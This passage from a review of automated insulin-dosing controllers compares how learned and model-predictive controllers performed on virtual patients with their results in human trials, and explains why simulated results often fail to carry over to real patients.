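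Hard limits on lows work differently, because no amount of time in range can make up for breaking them. A researcher could reject any controller that leaves patients below 54 mg/dL for more than 1% of the time, then compare the scores of the rest. Patient A's controller would pass if the lows were at 60 mg/dL but would fail, despite a COGI of almost 75, if they were at 45 mg/dL.

A limit can also apply while the controller is running, as in Kwon's safety filter. But that filter does not override the policy when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range had made it overreact and recommend sugar repeatedly. A patient at 75 mg/dL whose glucose is falling therefore gets no protection from it until glucose drops below 60.

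Pan and colleagues proposed comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and flagging large differences. They tested this method on traffic and COVID-19 tasks, where each detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one problem. The method would probably also struggle with insulin, since the doses from Laidlaw's example policy stayed close to the base policy's while glucose went far out of range. A monitor for a dosing policy should track the patient's glucose as well as the doses.

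None of these checks can detect a policy that relies on an error in the simulator's equations. Detecting one requires a test in a second simulator with different equations. Emerson and colleagues describe an earlier study by Fox in which a policy trained on an imperfect simulator of one adult still did better than policies trained only on recorded data. But both simulators could omit the same thing, such as ketones, and a good result in both would not reveal the omission.

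## What happens when a controller tested in simulation is used by real patients?

Controllers designed on virtual patients have worked in people, and one of them, Control-IQ, is on sale. Simulated trials have been better at ranking two automated systems than at predicting how well real people would do. Learned controllers have far fewer human results to compare with simulations, because most have never dosed a person.

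### Results from both sides

The model predictive controllers from the Universities of Pavia and Padova were tested in the simulator, then on people, then in the simulator again. After more than 5,000 hours of closed-loop control in several clinical centres, Toffanin, Di Palma and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial pancreas*, redesigned the controller to lower average glucose without causing more lows. They built a new sensor model from trial data and used patients' blood samples and pump records to retune the Kalman filter, the part of the controller that estimates hidden quantities from noisy readings. They also added limits to address dangers that the simulator leaves out, such as a pump shutoff.

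The team then tested the new controller on a new virtual population and in small pilot trials outside hospital, and reported that it improved on the old one. The simulation could show whether the new limits made ordinary control worse, but not whether they prevented ketoacidosis, which its equations don't include.

The University of Virginia's system went through many small trials before anyone used it for months at home. *Artificial pancreas treatment for outpatients with type 1 diabetes*, a 2018 review, lists trials of the university's earlier DiAs system in 16 adolescents for one day, 12 children for three days and 32 adolescents at a winter camp for five days. Across all the systems reviewed, automated delivery increased time in range by about 9.6 percentage points.

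*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reported on 168 people who used either Control-IQ or a pump and sensor without automation. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The Control-IQ group also spent 0.88 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL. The NHS's *Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* summarised a 16-week study of 101 children, in which time in range rose from 53% to 67% with the closed loop and from 51% to 55% without it.

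The table below compares human results with simulated ones. Only the Oregon (OHSU) and Virginia rows compare the same system in both settings. The other rows pair related treatments, so their differences also reflect different algorithms and patients. Two rows use a trial of PEPPER, a bolus calculator that adapts its advice by looking up similar past meals. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, in which adults used PEPPER and a standard calculator for 12 weeks each.

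| Treatment | Time in range (simulated / people) | Time below 70 mg/dL (simulated / people) | Gain over comparison, in points (simulated / people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bolus formula | over 95% / 58.4% | – | – |
| Improved bolus calculator, against a standard one (new model on digital twins / PEPPER) | 80.6% / 62.5% | – | +5.0 / +4.1, not significant |
| Automated insulin with user boluses, against a pump without it (Zhu's controller in adults / Control-IQ) | 80.9% / 71% | – / 0.88 points lower than comparison | +3.3 / +11 |
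| OHSU system, insulin alone | 78.1% / 74.3% | 3.4% / 2.8% | – |
| Virginia hybrid system, against the fully automated one | 84.9% / 84.3% | Failed the equivalence test | +8.3 / +6.9 |

Every gain was in the same direction in simulation and in real patients. The hybrid system beat the fully automated one in people by about as much as the digital twins had predicted. The simulated and real results agreed on time in range but not on low blood glucose.

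The largest gap is in the first row, where people do the dosing themselves. The figure of over 95% comes from virtual patients with exact carbohydrate counts and the right settings. The comparison group in the Control-IQ trial, which used pumps and sensors, reached 59% time in range, while the virtual adults on Zhu's baseline reached 77.6%. Virtual patients don't forget boluses unless a researcher programs them to. Simulated trials can therefore overstate the time in range people will reach and still understate how much automation will help them.

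### Learned controllers that people have used

The most direct comparison of a learned controller with an established one tested a neural network trained to copy the established one. Kovatchev's group at Virginia ran its existing MPC algorithm for about 4.5 million simulated days, across a wide range of bodies and behaviour, and trained the network to give the same doses. Fifteen adults then took part in a crossover trial, according to UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*. Each spent one 20-hour session in a hotel on the network and another on the original algorithm, in random order.

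Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.3% with the original algorithm, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. When both algorithms received the same inputs, their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, about 2% of the average virtual adult's basal rate. The network needed about a sixth of the original's computing time, which matters for software that must run inside a pump. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues suggest that machine learning may be most useful in the near term for reducing the computing time that proven controllers need.

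Training a controller to copy an established one avoids much of the problem of moving from simulation to real patients. The training target in each example was the dose that the MPC algorithm gave, so it would still have been correct if a virtual patient responded too strongly to insulin. The simulator only had to produce enough different situations. A policy trained on a reward lacks this protection, because simulated glucose levels determine which doses are rewarded.

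The trial was too short to provide much evidence about rare failures. Fifteen people used the network for a total of 300 hours. Even if a serious fault occurred once every 100 hours on average, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none.

A later Virginia study put a much smaller, 11-kilobyte network into a system called AIDANET. Six adults used it at home for a week with remote safety monitoring, and spent another week on their usual commercial systems. Without meal announcements, AIDANET kept them in range 67.7% of the time, with 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL. Time in range was about 18 percentage points lower than in the hotel study. The participants and algorithms differed, but home life and unannounced meals probably explain much of the gap.

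Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, developed RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Instead of a physiological simulator, they used a network trained on the records of 12,981 inpatients to predict a patient's glucose. A second network learned to choose doses by trying them on the first and by imitating the doctors' recorded doses. The glucose predictions were off by an average of 38 mg/dL, a large error for a simulator. The imitation probably mattered a good deal, since the recommended doses differed from the doctors' by only 1.1 units on average.

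The researchers first compared RL-DITR's doses with an expert panel's for 40 past patients. Its doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. This comparison measured agreement with experts, not the effect on patients. Endocrinologists then reviewed its recommendations at the bedside and accepted about 70% at first and 77.5% when they reviewed them again at least two weeks later.

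In the final step, 16 inpatients received doses based on RL-DITR's advice for five days, and physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Time in range rose from 61.4% in the first 24 hours to 85.5% in the last 24, while time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had a severe low. But the trial had no comparison group, and time in range would probably have risen with ordinary care, because the patients had been admitted to get their glucose under control, the hospital provided their meals, and specialists checked the doses.

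In a randomised trial of another hospital system, iNCDSS, adults with type 2 diabetes spent 76.4% of the time in range over five days when the software chose their doses and 73.6% when senior endocrinologists did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to +8.0 points, so the software was about as good as the specialists and may have been better. Doctors adopted 98.9% of its recommendations, so the trial was a fair test of the software's own doses under supervision.

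For type 1 diabetes, the most direct human test of reinforcement learning is also from Virginia. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes BPS_RL, a meal-dosing module that works without user input. A computer simulation helped the team get FDA permission for the trial, the same role simulation played in 2008. Sixteen adults were to use AIDANET at home for a week, complete two supervised 18-hour sessions, one with the module and one without, and then use the module at home for a week under remote monitoring.

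ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists this trial as enrolling and gives no results. UVA Health's *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* has since advertised a follow-on study of about nine weeks, mostly at home. Planning a longer study suggests that the first one raised no serious safety problem, but its data are needed to confirm this.

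| System | What the software learned | People and supervision | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-net artificial pancreas | To copy an MPC controller | 15 adults with type 1, 20 hours on each controller in a hotel | 86.1%, against 87.3% for the original |
| AIDANET with a small network | To copy an MPC controller | 6 adults with type 1, one week at home with remote monitoring | 67.7% without meal announcements |
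| RL-DITR | Doses, from reward and from doctors' records | 16 inpatients with type 2, five days, doctors reviewing doses | 61.4% rising to 85.5%, no comparison group |
| iNCDSS | Dose adjustments, by machine learning | Inpatients with type 2, five days, doctors reviewing doses | 76.4%, against 73.6% for specialists |
| BPS_RL | When and how much to dose for meals, from reward | 16 adults with type 1 planned, supervised and then at home | No published results |

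Rodrigues and colleagues, whose review covers the neural-network trials and iNCDSS, conclude that AI systems have been safe in the settings tested but have not consistently outperformed experts or established devices.

### What has been tested only in simulation

The reinforcement-learning controllers of Fox, Zhu, Emerson, Kwon and their colleagues dosed only virtual patients. So did the language models that Sarkar and the DiabAgent team tested.

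*Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an adviser for people who inject insulin and measure glucose with fingersticks, and says that the simulated results justify a first trial in humans. Basu, Kondrup and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that training for a new virtual patient produces a good policy sooner if it starts from a physiologically similar patient. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, attribute the lack of clinical use of such controllers to safety problems and inefficient training.

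Rodrigues and colleagues describe the closest thing to a human trial of a language-model controller. In this randomised trial, adults with type 2 diabetes reported their fasting glucose to an Amazon Alexa device, which told them how to change their basal insulin. The device used fixed dosing rules approved by clinicians, so the trial supports having patients talk to a machine about insulin but provides no evidence about letting a language model choose the dose.

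### Why results change outside the simulator

Meals cause much of the gap between simulated and real results. In most simulated trials with announced meals, the virtual patient takes the bolus on time, but real people often take it late or forget it. To study this, researchers testing a modified version of Control-IQ had 72 people aged 3 to 57 bolus 45 minutes after some of their meals, with and without a feature for late boluses. In the simple absorption model with a 55-minute time constant, an on-time bolus has delivered 26% of its insulin 55 minutes after the meal, while one taken 45 minutes late has delivered less than 2%.

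Software can try to detect a meal by itself, but it has to wait for glucose to rise. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a meal-detecting neural network in a randomised crossover trial, reported in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*. The network detected 83.3% of meals, after an average of 25.9 minutes, and 16.6% of its detections were false. Compared with MPC alone, it reduced time above 180 mg/dL in the four hours after unannounced meals by 10.8 percentage points, but the total rise in glucose was not significantly different.

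Commercial developers are pursuing the same goal. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reviews the first human data on MiniMed Vivera. In the study, 24 adults went through three consecutive three-week phases, starting with full meal announcements. The early results suggest that Vivera may keep people within glucose targets without meal announcements, but the study is too small to confirm this.

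Carbohydrate counting adds a separate error. In a simulator, researchers choose the size of this error, usually at random for each meal, but a real person may misjudge the same dish every time. In the AIDANET study, participants spent one day counting carbohydrate and another using a simplified "Easy Bolus". The simplified method had the highest time in range of the approaches tested, at 70.5%. The study was too small to show that counting is useless, with six people and one day per method, and cautious insulin settings may have lowered time in range on the counting day. But a simulator that assumed accurate counts would almost always favour counting.

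The UVA/Padova simulator does not model exercise, and researchers often test exercise software only on simulators that do. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that one decision-support program for exercise has been tested only on OHSU virtual patients doing standard 30-minute sessions. Real exercise varies far more, and a controller has to detect it before it can respond.

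One randomised crossover trial has tested an OHSU-style approach in people. An MPC controller used heart rate and movement data from a smartwatch to adjust insulin automatically, while a simpler comparison system asked the user to confirm any exercise it detected. During a 12-hour clinic session, time below 70 mg/dL was 1.3% with the automatic system and 2.5% with the comparison system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average glucose in the two hours after exercise was lower with the automatic system (131 vs 144 mg/dL), but its time in range over the full 76 hours was also lower (71.2% vs 75.5%).

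Evidence is thinnest for **illness**. RL-DITR was trained on hospital patients' records, but the researchers excluded anyone with an acute illness or surgery, so its results are weak evidence about sick patients. The nearest evidence is for ordinary automated insulin delivery. *Automated insulin delivery demonstrates efficacy in glycemic management in the hospital* (ADA Meeting News, 2026) reports a randomised trial in hospital patients whose glucose was hard to manage, in which automated delivery gave better results than several daily injections guided by a sensor. Automated delivery can evidently work for at least some sick people in hospital, but nobody has shown the same for a learned controller or for someone with a fever at home.

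The right settings are hard to find when a patient's insulin sensitivity keeps changing. The Pavia method of day-to-day adjustment worked well in simulation, where each virtual patient's sensitivity varied around a fixed value and a stable best setting therefore existed. *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison* (2022) tested automatic adjustment with a different MPC system in people. After 13 weeks, the software had raised carbohydrate ratios by a median of 45% and time in range had not improved significantly. For someone with a ratio of 10 g per unit, that change cuts the bolus for a 60 g meal from 6 units to about 4.

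The participants already had very good control, which left little room for improvement, whereas the virtual patients started with ratios that were up to 20% wrong. The Virginia trial that re-optimised settings every two weeks did better, but its participants were also experimenting on their own digital twins.

The standard equations barely cover equipment failures. One person in the Control-IQ group developed ketoacidosis during the six months because of a pump equipment problem, which no trial on the UVA/Padova simulator could have shown. Participants also had the system in closed-loop mode only 90% of the time. If they did no better than the comparison group during the other 10%, their time in range with the controller working was about 72%, so the interruptions lowered their overall time in range by roughly one percentage point. Researchers had to stop another trial, PEPPER, early when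 a device it relied on went off the market.

Using the system changes people's behaviour, and the change can go in either direction. In a trial of ABC4D, another adaptive bolus calculator, people accepted 78.7% of its meal doses, compared with 93.5% from an ordinary calculator, and they reduced its doses more often. Time in range rose by a median of 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and 1.9 with the ordinary calculator, a difference that was not significant. The trial can't show whether the algorithm gave poor advice or people distrusted good advice.

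In the Alexa trial, by contrast, participants using the voice assistant took 82.9% of their insulin as instructed, against 50.2% with standard care, and received an average of 7.3 dose adjustments over eight weeks instead of 1.6. Their fasting glucose fell by 46 mg/dL, while the other group's rose by 23. A simulation in which every patient takes every dose would not have shown the improvement in adherence.

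### Learning from real patients instead

One way to address these gaps is to replace the equations with a model trained on real records, which already contain late boluses, bad guesses and faulty sensors. Emerson and colleagues tried this, but the network they used confused the effects of insulin and carbohydrate, and its predictions were less accurate in the situations that matter most for safety.

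The researchers used the users' own notes to label about 6,600 events, 70% of them exercise and 20% high-fat meals. Adding these labels did not improve the network's glucose predictions during exercise or after fatty food. A note such as "cycling" gives neither the effort nor the duration, so it may contain too little information to help.

The data also came from an unusual group. Of the 184 people who had donated records, only 18 met the requirements, mainly because the study needed software that logs every basal dose. All 18 were white, two were female, and their average HbA1c was about 6.5%, much better than most people with type 1 diabetes achieve. A simulator trained on their data would reproduce the habits of skilled users.

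Researchers, including Ibrahim's and Dolatpour Fathkouhi's teams, have since built the rule that insulin lowers glucose into training. Others have trained policies directly on learned models. The policies in *GUIDE*, which recommend boluses and snacks, learn by interacting with GLIMMER, a glucose predictor trained separately on each of 25 people's records. The best policy reached 85.5% time in range.

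That figure was measured inside GLIMMER, the predictor GUIDE uses. When Namazi and Shakeri tested a version of GLIMMER on simulated patients, it got the direction of the effect of an added bolus wrong in more than 90% of cases after 30 minutes. GUIDE's version may be better because it receives meal data, which theirs did not. But a policy trained on a predictor that reverses the effect of insulin would learn the wrong doses. GUIDE also assumes that people follow every recommendation, but people in the ABC4D trial rejected about one in five.
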